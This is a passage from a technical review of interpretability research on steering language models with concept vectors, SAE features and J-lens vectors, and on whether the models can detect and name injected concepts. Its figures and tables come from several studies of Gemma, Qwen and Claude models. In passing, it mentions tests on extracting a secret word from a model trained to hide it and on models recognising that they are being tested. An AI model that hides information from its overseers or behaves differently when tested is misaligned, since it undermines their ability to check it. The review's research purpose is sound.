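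The spread of the cosines is more informative than their mean of 0.032. Their standard deviation was 0.281, whereas random directions in 5,376 dimensions would give 1/√5376, or about 0.014, so many pairs are far from perpendicular. The average squared cosine is 0.281² + 0.032², or about 0.08. For vectors spread evenly over n dimensions, that average would be 1/n, so these vectors are about as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over only 12 or 13 dimensions.

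Much of this concentration is along one axis. The researchers scaled all 500 vectors to the same length and found that the direction along which they varied most accounted for 18.4% of the variance. They interpreted this axis using a direction almost parallel to it (cosine 0.97). The logit lens showed "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Prompts about code, science and concrete objects fell towards the factual end. Prompts about abstract concepts, about the model's own identity, or in which a speaker corrects themselves fell towards the uncertain end. Adding the direction to the model's activations made its replies more assertive and less cautious.

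All 500 vectors have a position on this axis, so it can't be the meaning of any one concept and belongs to the type part of the formula above. "Tell me about karma" calls for a more careful answer than "Tell me about garlic", which calls for facts. The recipe records the activation just before the answer begins, so it may well exaggerate the difference, though that is again an inference.

Ordinary text also varies along this axis, so the axis isn't purely a product of the prompt. In a sample of web and document text, scientific abstracts and legal documents scored high, while opinion pieces and heavily hedged passages scored low. Rebuilding the 500 vectors from a prompt that doesn't ask for an explanation would show how much the original prompt contributes.

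The same axis predicts which injections the model detects. The researchers split the concepts into 242 that the model detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. The difference between the two groups' average vectors is almost parallel to the main axis. The search for the main axis did not use detection rates, so the method did not force the two directions to agree. A concept's position along the difference direction explains about 31% of the variation in detection rates, while a linear prediction from the whole vector explains 44%.

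To test whether the direction affects detection, the researchers exchanged parts of vectors between the two groups:

| | Original vector | Only this component exchanged | Everything else exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

A single component thus affects detection about as much as all the rest of the vector. Vector length has little effect, with longer vectors detected slightly less often. A "garlic" vector may therefore be easier to notice than a "karma" vector partly because of their positions on this axis. All the words share the axis, so a vector's position on it does little to identify the concept.

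Other shared directions carry more information about the concept's category. After removing the difference direction from the often-detected vectors, the researchers found one direction that ran from animals to abstract states and another that ran from emotions to professions. A model that detected only the second might identify the injected word as a profession, but it could not distinguish "surgeons" from "economists".

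### Random and reversed vectors

Researchers inject random vectors to check whether a model reports any sufficiently large disturbance. In Lindsey's test, Opus 4.1 rarely reported even long ones. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma 3 27B reported none of 150 random vectors but 44.7% of concept vectors of the same relative size. The gap was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reported 21.3% of the random vectors and 30.0% of the concept vectors.

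A random vector is a fairly easy control to pass because it can match a concept vector in length but have little of that length along the directions that matter for detection. In 5,376 dimensions, a random vector has on average 1/5376 of its squared length, or about 0.02%, along any given axis. Gemma's word vectors have roughly 18% of theirs along the main axis alone. A random mixture of many word vectors would be a harder control, because it would lie among the same directions without representing any one word.

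When a model has been trained to detect injections, the result also depends on that training. Rivera and Africa's version of Gemma 2 9B correctly reported no injection for 94% of random vectors. But it had learned to do this from its detection training examples, one in eight of which paired a random vector with that answer.

Reversing a vector's sign keeps its length and puts it on the same line as the original, which makes it a closer match than a random vector. Opus 4.1 noticed Lindsey's reversed vectors about as often as the originals. For a word-prompt vector, the reversal is

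−v(bread) = average over baseline words − h(bread)

The reversed bread vector is the average for desks, gondolas, honey and the other baseline words, minus bread. No word stands for that combination, so the vector can't test whether a model can name what was injected. Reversing a vector made from matched opposites, such as "no control over a situation" minus "in control", does give a vector with an obvious candidate meaning.

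Lindsey suspects that Opus 4.1 made up the names it gave for random and reversed vectors. Lederman and Mahowald found that models do this even with ordinary word vectors, where the right answer is known. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. Opus 4.1's names were more varied, so some could reflect real content in the vectors. Researchers could check this by injecting the same reversed vector many times. If the model kept giving the same unusual name for that vector and different names for others, it would probably be responding to something in the vector, though no one could say whether the name was right.

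A model can detect a reversed vector without finding a meaning in it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* identified components in Gemma 3 27B that promote the answer "No" when the model is asked about an injection. They are most active when there is no injection, and many of them become less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector has its original sign or the reverse. The researchers also took 1,000 pairs of often-detected word vectors and subtracted the vectors in each pair from each other. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model detected both A minus B and B minus A.

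## Vectors from sparse autoencoder features

With contrastive pairs and word prompts, researchers start with a concept and build a vector for it. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the SAE first learns thousands of directions, and researchers then look for one that matches the concept they want to inject. They don't have to choose a baseline, because the vector isn't computed from prompts about the concept. The main difficulty is finding out what each direction means.

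### How training produces the vector

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations z, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is much longer than x, but the function σ sets nearly all of its entries to zero. A common choice for σ, called JumpReLU, keeps a value that exceeds a learned threshold and replaces any other value with zero. In the SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used with Gemma 2 9B, z has about 131,000 entries, of which only ten or so are active at a typical token. Training needs no labels and minimises

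loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the price of each one.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the residual stream. When feature i has activation zᵢ, the decoder adds zᵢ times column i to the reconstruction. This is the same operation as injecting a concept vector at strength α, so researchers use the decoder column as v.

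The encoder also has a set of weights for each feature, but these distinguish the feature from others and may point in a different direction from the vector the feature adds to the stream. Suppose bread adds (1, 0) to the stream and butter adds (0.8, 0.6). An encoder that responds to bread and ignores butter could use the weights (0.6, −0.8), because their dot product with the butter vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Injecting those weights would add 5/3 units of bread and subtract 4/3 units of butter.

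Some researchers clamp the feature instead of adding its column. They set zᵢ to a fixed value α, decode, and restore whatever part of x the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The result is

x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the decoder column. Clamping therefore adds the same direction, but the amount varies from token to token with how active the feature already was.

### Finding a feature for a concept

The easiest way to find a bread feature is to search the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. A language model wrote most of these labels from the texts that activated each feature most. A researcher can also run the model on texts with and without the concept and pick the feature whose activation best separates them. Finally, a researcher can look at the tokens a feature promotes, either by applying the logit lens to its decoder column or by amplifying the feature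 and recording which tokens become more likely.

These methods can lead to different features. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they compared the labelled feature with a mean difference computed from 144 example texts. They first tested how well each vector detected the concept in new passages. The score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They then used the vectors for steering, and a judge model rated the output from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

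| Vector | Detecting the concept in text | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the feature with example texts almost closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering. The feature that best detects a concept in text may not make the model write about it.

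The comparison with mean differences is less clear, because the mean difference was computed from fresh texts about the label, whereas the SAE feature was judged against a label that may have been wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE result to the labels, which they say often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels with tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each tag to features that were active unusually often in posts with that tag. On several of the sites' topics, the resulting features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as a light form of fine-tuning did in *AxBench*, though less well than a prompt. Because they kept only the 50 best matches at a time, the result shows that some SAE features steer well when correctly labelled, but it provides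 little evidence about a typical feature.

### Recognising a word and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored each feature's input and output roles separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for its decoder column. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience,". They then measured how much probability the most probable token on the list gained, with a small adjustment for its rank.

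One feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary", and the five highest tokens on its list were all spellings of "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". In contrast, a feature for "hair" at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to describe a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

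In a naming test, a model given the "primary" vector might well answer "school" and get no credit, even though the label was correct. The experimenter could not predict this from the logit lens, which ranks "primary" first. The "hair" vector should be much easier to name, but a correct answer would be weak evidence that the model had read a meaning, because the output score measures almost the same thing as forced naming. This problem would be most severe for a direction defined by the vocabulary token itself.

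The few features that score highly on both measures can also be misleading. Amplifying a feature for "contact" produced "lenses", and amplifying one for "long" produced "term". These outputs are words that tend to follow the word the feature represents, just as a vector containing "Barack" can produce "Obama".

The two roles mostly occur at different depths. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of each model and output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. Injection tests on Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma 3 27B worked best about 60% to 67% of the way through the model. If those models follow the same pattern, few features at the best depth for the test are closely tied to a word in either the input or the output.

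Filtering by output score helps with steering, though by less than the headline figures suggest. The number of listed tokens in a short continuation rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4 when the researchers kept only features with output scores above 0.9. Since both measures use the same token list, some of that rise is built in. The *AxBench* test is more independent because a judge compares the text with the feature's label. These are the steering scores for Gemma 2 9B:

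| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that this happened because their rerun drew different instructions or because the judge was unstable. Each concept had only one feature, so filtering out a feature also removed its concept, and the last row is therefore an average over an easier set of concepts.

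Jørgensen and Hansen found that dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference. Their tags describe the topic of a whole post, and the researchers counted how often a feature was active across the post. This method may favour features for topics over features for individual words, which could explain why texts were a better guide in their experiment.

A feature can also fail because the injection is too weak, so a naming test has to set the strength for each layer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 of a 9B model failed to respond at any strength in the range, compared with 46% at layer 36. A late-layer feature that the model cannot name at a standard strength may therefore still have a clear effect at a higher one.

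### How reliable the label is

The correct answer for a word-prompt vector is the word used to build it. The label for an SAE feature is usually another model's guess from a handful of examples, so if the tested model's reply doesn't match the label, either one could be wrong.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested how well labels predict what an amplified feature makes the model write. They collected one set of texts that Gemma 2 2B wrote with the feature amplified and two sets it wrote with other features amplified. A judge model then had to pick the right set using only the label. For residual stream features, it succeeded 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating texts and 56.5% with labels based on the tokens the logit lens lists. Guessing would give 33.3%. If the judge guessed whenever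 a label didn't help, the labels helped for only about 24% and 35% of features, respectively.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels matched in 41 cases. In 23, one label was a more general version of the other, and in another 23 the labels described different but compatible aspects. The remaining 13 had no clear relation. One feature was active on text about competition in business but promoted words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". A reader that answered "war" would describe the vector's effect correctly, but a judge with the label "business competition" would probably reject the answer. All 100 features had labels that passed tests on both the input and the output side, so mismatches are probably more common among features in general.

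Some features have no label because no text in the reference dataset activates them. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of features are like this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of the residual stream features they tried from this group, often with a prompt of one ordinary token taken from the feature's output side. A missing label may therefore reflect the choice of dataset.

The most direct estimate of label error comes from Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*. They inspected 200 random features from an SAE with 262,000 features, trained on layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the activating texts had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. Thus 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label, with a margin of error of roughly four or five percentage points.

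Inaccurate labels limit what a naming score can show. If a wrong label never matches a correct answer, a perfect reader tested on that whole SAE would score about 11.5%, and a reader that names half the features correctly would score 40% with labels that are 80% accurate. Researchers can filter out doubtful labels, as Meng and colleagues did, but the score then applies only to features that are easy to describe.

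#### Split and missing features

An SAE with more features may divide a concept into narrower variants, which researchers call feature splitting. Bread could end up as separate features for baking instructions, sandwiches and the word "bread" in grocery lists. If an experimenter injects the sandwich feature, "bread" is too broad as the expected answer. Picking the feature with the best statistics doesn't solve this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the top-scoring features are not reliably the best ones to steer with. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a classifier trained on the concept tend to steer about equally well, so a group of features may represent the concept, with no single best member.

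A concept may also have no feature of its own. Suppose it occurs at a fraction p of tokens and contributes a component of length m that no existing feature can rebuild. A new feature for it would reduce the average training loss by

p(m² − λ)

because it removes an error of m² at those tokens and costs λ each time it is active. For two concepts with the same m, one that occurs ten times as often is worth ten times as much. The number of features is fixed, so rare concepts tend to lose out. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise suspect that popular topics are more likely to get features. They also caution that the features an SAE learns are not an exhaustive list. An experimenter who wants to inject "amphitheaters" might have to settle for ancient architecture, whereas a word prompt would produce a vector for the exact word.

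### The bread vector broken into features

SAEs can also show what a vector made by another recipe contains. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did this for the word-prompt vector for "bread", injected at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B. It graphed the features through which the injection affected the model's answer about whether it had detected something. A feature's importance in the graph depends on how much the injection changes its activation and how much that change affects the answer, added up as the injection strength rises from zero.

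At the injection layer, the graph includes food features and features unrelated to the concept. One food feature is labeled "Food preferences and meal descriptions", which is broader than bread. A vector built from one word thus changes several features. Some of them would probably respond to other words too, which fits the idea that the recipe leaves in a part shared by many concepts.

The graph traces only how the model detects an injection, so a feature for the exact word "bread" could be strongly active and still be absent because it has little influence on the yes-or-no answer. The researchers made a second graph after adding a trained vector that encourages the model to report injections. In that graph, the food feature feeds into features for clauses about states and for the boundaries of answers, and the path ends at a feature for tokens that come before "yes". This path explains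 how food content can help trigger a report, but judging by their labels, the features at its end would not lead the model to say "bread".

Naming seems to draw on many features. The same researchers used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct what a layer computes, to study the layers after the injection. They found about 441,000 features whose activity rises with the injection and which help suppress the default "no". Some are specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others are general, such as one for interjections. Resetting all of them to their normal values cut forced naming from 57.7% to 38.3%. The model could still name many concepts without them, so much of the information must also reach the output through other routes.

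Injecting a single decoder column is a different test from injecting the word-prompt vector, because it leaves out the other directions that normally come with the word. The vector's meaning may be clearer without them, but they may also help the model detect the injection or find the right word.

### Training a model to name features

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters to describe a feature from its decoder column alone. They called the result a verbalizer. Its prompt mentions an internal intervention and asks the model to complete the sentence "The target concept is:", so the model has to give a name, as in forced naming. The researchers add the column d at the last four tokens of the prompt:

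h′ = h + αn̄(d/‖d‖)

Here n̄ is the average length of the four activations before the injection. With their default α of 0.2, the added vector is a fifth of that length, whatever the original length of the column. They trained only the layers after the injection, so the earlier layers still produce the activations that the SAE had learned to reconstruct.

The training targets were Neuronpedia labels. To remove bad ones, the researchers had a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters check each label against the activating texts. They kept a label if the texts shared a consistent pattern, the label was specific, and it covered at least 87.5% of the examples. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the remaining labels word by word, using up to 48,000 features per SAE.

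They tested it on features it had not seen in training. One set of 1,000 met the same standard as the training data and another 1,000 met a stricter one. A further 200 met the stricter standard and came from the low-numbered end of the SAE, which has more features with good labels. The Qwen3 model compared each answer with the label and accepted synonyms, broader or narrower concepts, and strong direct associations. These are the agreement rates for the 27-billion-parameter model at layer 16:

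| Features used in training | Training standard | Stricter standard | Stricter standard, low-numbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

Training improves the score greatly, and 1,500 examples produce most of the gain. The untrained model's failure may have more to do with the depth of the injection than with the choice of SAE features. Layer 16 is only a quarter of the way through the model, and *Did I See It or Think It?* reports that the same model named no concepts when word-prompt vectors were injected at layer 21.

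After training, injecting at earlier layers worked better. With 12,000 training examples, agreement on the first set fell from 48.1% at layer 16 to 24.5% at layer 53. An earlier injection leaves more layers to process the vector and, in this design, more layers to train. Meng and colleagues point out that each layer has its own SAE, so differences between the features may also contribute. The injection strength, α, mattered little above a minimum. Agreement on the first set was 18.9% at an α of 0.01 but between 50.6% and 53.6% at every value tested from 0.1 to 1.

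The verbalizer generalised beyond the SAE it was trained on. On features from a separate 65,000-feature SAE trained on the same layer, it agreed with 64.4% of the labels that met the training standard. It also worked on features from the smallest Gemma model after a linear map translated them into the larger model's activation space, with 18.2% agreement, about the same as the 17.6% for a verbalizer trained on the small model itself.

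An answer can match a feature's label without correctly naming the concept. The verbalizer has learned what Neuronpedia labels usually look like, so it may sometimes match one by giving a common kind of answer, which an untrained model would not do. Comparing its answers with shuffled labels would measure this effect. Some of the test concepts may also have appeared in training, even though the test features did not. For example, the verbalizer describes one SAE feature as "lessons learned" and another as "lessons", although their directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.09. If one such feature is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the verbalizer has already been trained on the answer.

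The verbalizer's answer was sometimes better than the label. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the verbalizer answered "forever", the word on which the feature was consistently most active. For another feature, it answered "gu- prefix", which fits activating words as different as "guarana" and "gucci". The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often this happens. They suggest that decoder columns from an early layer can encode a word or even a few letters, and that a trained reader can report it. In these cases, the leaked word is also the right answer, because the feature's meaning is little more than the token.

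The verbalizer could also combine features. When the researchers injected the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, it output "love of coffee". This is hard to explain as a lookup from each direction to one stored label, though again the examples are hand-picked.

Karvonen and colleagues had less success when they added SAE features to the training data for their activation oracles, which answer many kinds of questions about activations. They trained SAEs with 65,000 features on three layers of Qwen3-8B and had GPT-5 mini label the first 20,000 features in each. They kept a label only if it scored above 80% on an automatic test of how well it predicted the feature's activity. About 15,000 labels per layer passed, a far higher share than in the manual check by Meng and colleagues, but the SAEs, the features sampled and the standards all differed.

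Each label became four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature for sports stadiums was related to sports, or whether it was related to libraries. This gave about 180,000 training examples. In a separate task, the oracle had to predict the five texts that most strongly activated a feature, given only its vector. This task avoids label error because it uses no labels, but it trains the oracle only on what activates a feature.

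The oracle became much better at describing SAE features, but it didn't surpass GPT-5 mini, which could read the activating texts. It improved modestly on some new classification tasks. On the tests that mattered most to the researchers, such as extracting a secret word from a model trained to hide it, the extra data helped little and sometimes made results slightly worse. Generating the labels cost about $1,000, and the researchers left SAE features out of the final training data.

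## How much of a vector is the word itself

If a vector pushes a model to say "bread", the model will probably say "bread" in answer to almost any question that takes a noun. A correct name would then show that the push worked, but not that the model had detected anything about its own state. Lindsey makes a similar point about a simpler test, in which he injected word vectors and asked the model only "What are you thinking about?" Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the word more often than the other models. He considers these successes less impressive than those in the main test, since a tendency to talk about the word would explain them. He accepts that even in the main test, steering could produce the name once the model has detected the injection.

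Morris and Plunkett warn about this problem, which they call causal bypassing, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Injecting a bread vector makes the report "I am thinking about bread" true, but the model may produce that report because the vector raises the score of the token "bread". The usual reply is that detection, where the model says whether anything was injected, has no such shortcut because the concept of bread doesn't make the answer "yes" more likely.

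How well the reply holds depends on the model. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured how far an injection raised the score of "Yes" over "No" in Llama-3.1-8B, across 40 combinations of layer and strength. The score rose no more for the question about an injected thought than for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so a general bias towards "yes" accounted for the whole effect. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, still detected injections without false positives when *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tried a prompt that rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept. Removing the 200 internal features that most directly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference either.

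Even in Gemma, this supports only the model's "yes", not the name it gives. The model could notice the disturbance by one mechanism and then name the concept because the vector favours a particular token. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking only where the injection is, as Rubin and colleagues did with their numbered sentences. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether the model could tell which of ten listed tokens held the injection. It also scored the tokens without any injection, to see which ones the model would tend to pick anyway. These tests don't show whether a model can name a concept. To judge that, it helps to know how strongly each vector favours its own word.

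### Measuring the push towards the word

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls this property verbalizability and defines it as

verbalizability(v) = max over t of v · W_U[t]

Here W_U[t] is the unembedding's vector for token t, and t ranges over the single-token spellings of the concept's name, such as "Bread", "bread" and "bread" with a space before it. The formula takes the highest score among these spellings. This score is a logit lens reading for one word, without the normalisation the model applies before the unembedding. Because it is a raw score and not a rank, doubling a vector's length doubles its verbalizability.

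The researchers tested whether verbalizability explains why Gemma 3 27B detects some word-prompt vectors and misses others. Verbalizability had a rank correlation of 0.367 with detection, compared with 0.607 for a vector's position on the axis running from factual to uncertain content. The highest score for any token in the vocabulary, whether or not it named the concept, had a correlation of 0.087. The researchers also rotated rarely detected vectors towards the nearest token directions, but this didn't raise detection.

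Even the 0.367 may have little to do with words. Verbalizability has a correlation of 0.605 with position on the factual axis, so it could predict detection simply because the two go together. The partial correlation, which holds position on the axis constant, is

(0.367 − 0.605 × 0.607) / √((1 − 0.605²)(1 − 0.607²)) ≈ 0

On these figures, a stronger push towards the word makes a vector no easier to detect once its position on the axis is known.

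These results all concern detection, and naming could behave differently. A vector that strongly favours "bread" might be no easier to notice than any other but much easier to name. The direct test would correlate verbalizability with forced naming. The rotation experiment can't replace that test, because the nearest token direction may not belong to the concept's name.

The researchers excluded 81 of the 500 concepts from the verbalizability analysis because these had no single-token name. Those concepts would be useful cases to examine, since no single token could give away the whole answer. If the model named them as often as the other 419, leakage would look less important. A lower rate could reflect leakage or the tendency of longer names to be rarer words.

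#### Why late layers make naming easier

Forced naming in Gemma rises towards the late injection layers, as one would expect if the vector were supplying the word. Suppose an experimenter adds the vector after the last layer. Leaving out normalisation, the scores for the next token are

W_U(h + αv) = W_U h + αW_U v

The first term is the model's output without the injection. The second is the logit lens reading of the vector, multiplied by the injection strength. At this depth, forced naming tests little more than whether the second term outweighs the first. If the vector is injected earlier, the remaining layers may turn its meaning into a word, but they may also lose that meaning.

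Part of the rise may come from the size of the injection. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports that concept vectors in the same model become about twenty times longer between layers 21 and 41. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* multiplies the raw vector by a strength α that doesn't depend on the vector's length, so the same α produces a much larger injection at a later layer. The residual stream usually grows with depth, which would offset some of this. A fair comparison would scale the injection to the same fraction of the stream's length at each layer.

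### Vectors built from a word the model could say

J-lens vectors, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take leakage to its extreme. Each one belongs to a token in the vocabulary, and researchers compute it from what makes the model say that token. They start with a matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_t is the residual stream at position t in the chosen layer, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much each number in the final stream changes when a number in the earlier one changes slightly. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes most of what is peculiar to any one text. The J-lens vector for a word w is then

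v_w = Jᵀu_w

where u_w is the word's vector in the unembedding. A small addition δ at the chosen layer changes the final stream by about Jδ, so it changes the word's score by

u_w · Jδ = v_w · δ

Of all small changes δ of a given length, the one that points along v_w raises the word's score the most on average. If J left every vector unchanged, v_w would equal u_w and the method would reduce to the logit lens.

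The average includes words the model might say much later, but *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds through mathematical analysis that the average mostly reflects near-term outputs, along with a sparse set of concepts. Injecting a J-lens vector is therefore close to directly telling the model to say the word soon.

Injecting a word's J-lens vector usually makes the model rank that word first. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added these vectors about halfway through 19 language models and scored 1,500 candidate words. In 18 of the models, the injected word ranked first for 92% to 100% of the words tested. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 52% at that depth but 98.7% when the vector was added about three-quarters of the way through.

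Injecting the vector also changed the probabilities of other words. The change in each word's probability had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the overlap between its J-lens vector and the injected one, compared with at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. So even a vector computed for a single token also favours words with similar vectors.

#### Reporting an injected word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested J-lens vectors in two kinds of verbal report, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens reading. The researchers measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the activations contained and swapped the two amounts. The model then said it had thought of rugby. Across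 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

In the second experiment, an injection test, the researchers added one J-lens vector throughout the user's message but not during the reply. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the right concept in most trials. When they injected "lightning", the word appeared where the reply had to name the thought and not earlier. They take this to mean that the vector makes the word available to report and doesn't simply force the model to say it. This evidence is limited because grammar strongly favours other words at most earlier positions, so a moderate increase in a noun's probability could have had no visible effect until the sentence needed a noun.

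In a control without any injection, Sonnet 4.5's default answer, "elephant", was already near the top of the J-lens reading at the comma after "If so" in the question. The researchers inferred that the model partly draws its answer from whatever is already prominent in its activations while it reads the question.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the injection in models that run the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro-2.6B, the injected word's rank among possible answers improved steadily as the injection got stronger, until the model could report the word. Either a direct push or real reading would produce this pattern.

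#### The part of a word-prompt vector that the model can report

The same researchers then took ordinary "Tell me about" vectors for Sonnet 4.5 and split each one in two. One part was the best approximation they could build by adding together 16 J-lens vectors, using only positive amounts. The other part was whatever remained. They scaled both to the same length and repeated the swap experiment:

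| Vectors used for the swap | New word among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| Part built from 16 J-lens vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The J-lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length. Scaling therefore made this part roughly four times its natural length relative to the whole vector. The added length alone doesn't explain the result, because the remainder produced few correct reports in the injection test even at several times the strength. The J-lens part did nearly as well as pure J-lens vectors.

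Later layers could also have turned the remainder back into a push towards the word. To check this, the researchers held the relevant J-lens components at their normal values throughout the model. The remainder's effect then fell to zero in the swap experiment and almost to zero in the injection test. So in Sonnet 4.5, a word-prompt vector leads to a correct name almost entirely through J-lens directions.

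This strongly supports the leakage objection, but it doesn't show that the model reports only the word's own token. Sixteen J-lens vectors can include "baking", "dough" and "loaf" as well as "bread". Researchers could remove the vectors for every spelling of "bread" and test whether the remaining ones still lead to the right answer.

J-lens directions also do more than make the model say their words. Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" to a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, it answered "6". Similar swaps changed the answer as predicted in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. The word "ant" can't directly supply the answer "6", so later layers must be using the direction as a concept.

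The researchers found that swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers. That would be surprising if the animal swap worked only because the "ant" vector contains some of the "6" vector.

This suggests that naming tests would do better to ask how many legs the injected animal has than which animal it is. To answer "8" correctly, the model would have to use the meaning of "spider", though a vector for "spider" may still favour words related to the answer. High scores are unlikely, since even a swap within an ordinary prompt often fails. The researchers made swaps such as replacing "France" with "China" in prompts asking for various facts. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

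#### Outside criticism

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, points out that a link between J-lens vectors and verbal reports isn't surprising in itself, because the method selects for effects on what the model says. The original researchers acknowledge this and find it more interesting that the same vectors affect reasoning.

Anthropic also invited an outside researcher to review the work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* finds the reasoning experiments convincing but is more sceptical of interventions in which the model then writes a longer answer. Its "boring hypothesis" for these is that the vector just steers the model to say or avoid a given token. The reviewer had in mind experiments on whether models recognise that they are being tested, but the hypothesis applies at least as well to naming an injected concept.

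The reviewer's team repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping J-lens vectors had a positive but weak effect on verbal reports. In the factual reasoning test, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, unlike in Claude. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the evidence that J-lens vectors carry usable meanings is much stronger for Claude than for open-weight models.

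### Keeping the word out

The simplest precaution is to build the vector from prompts that never use the word, but the vector can still push the model towards saying it. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, one text describes a boot striking a sphere without using the word "ball". At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. The logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation, so a researcher using it would have found no sign of the sport's name.

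*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a more direct test. Its reasoning experiments used vectors for concepts such as China, built from prompts that only implied them. About 10–15% of the variance in these vectors lay along J-lens directions, compared with 6–7% for the "Tell me about" vectors. The comparison is rough because the first figure used 25 J-lens vectors and the second used 16, but leaving out the word didn't make the vectors less verbalizable. An indirect prompt makes the model work out the concept, which may itself prepare the model to say it.

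#### Other languages

A researcher could also build the bread vector from prompts in French or Chinese and ask for the name in English. If languages share the concept but not the word, averaging the vectors from several languages should dilute each word. In the earlier toy vector, the concept part has length 3 and the word part has length 2, so the word makes up 31% of the squared length. After averaging over four languages, each word contributes a part of length 0.5. If these parts are perpendicular, together they make up 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, of the squared length.

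Averaging over languages doesn't dilute the English word if the model uses that word internally whatever language it reads, because the word is then present in every language's activations. Sonnet 4.5 does this at least sometimes. When it was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the character for "long".

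The outside reviewer warns that English words may rank high partly because their output vectors are longer. The reviewer also expects Chinese models to use a mixture of languages. In practice, one can check the finished vector by applying both lenses to it and looking for the English name.

#### Names with several tokens

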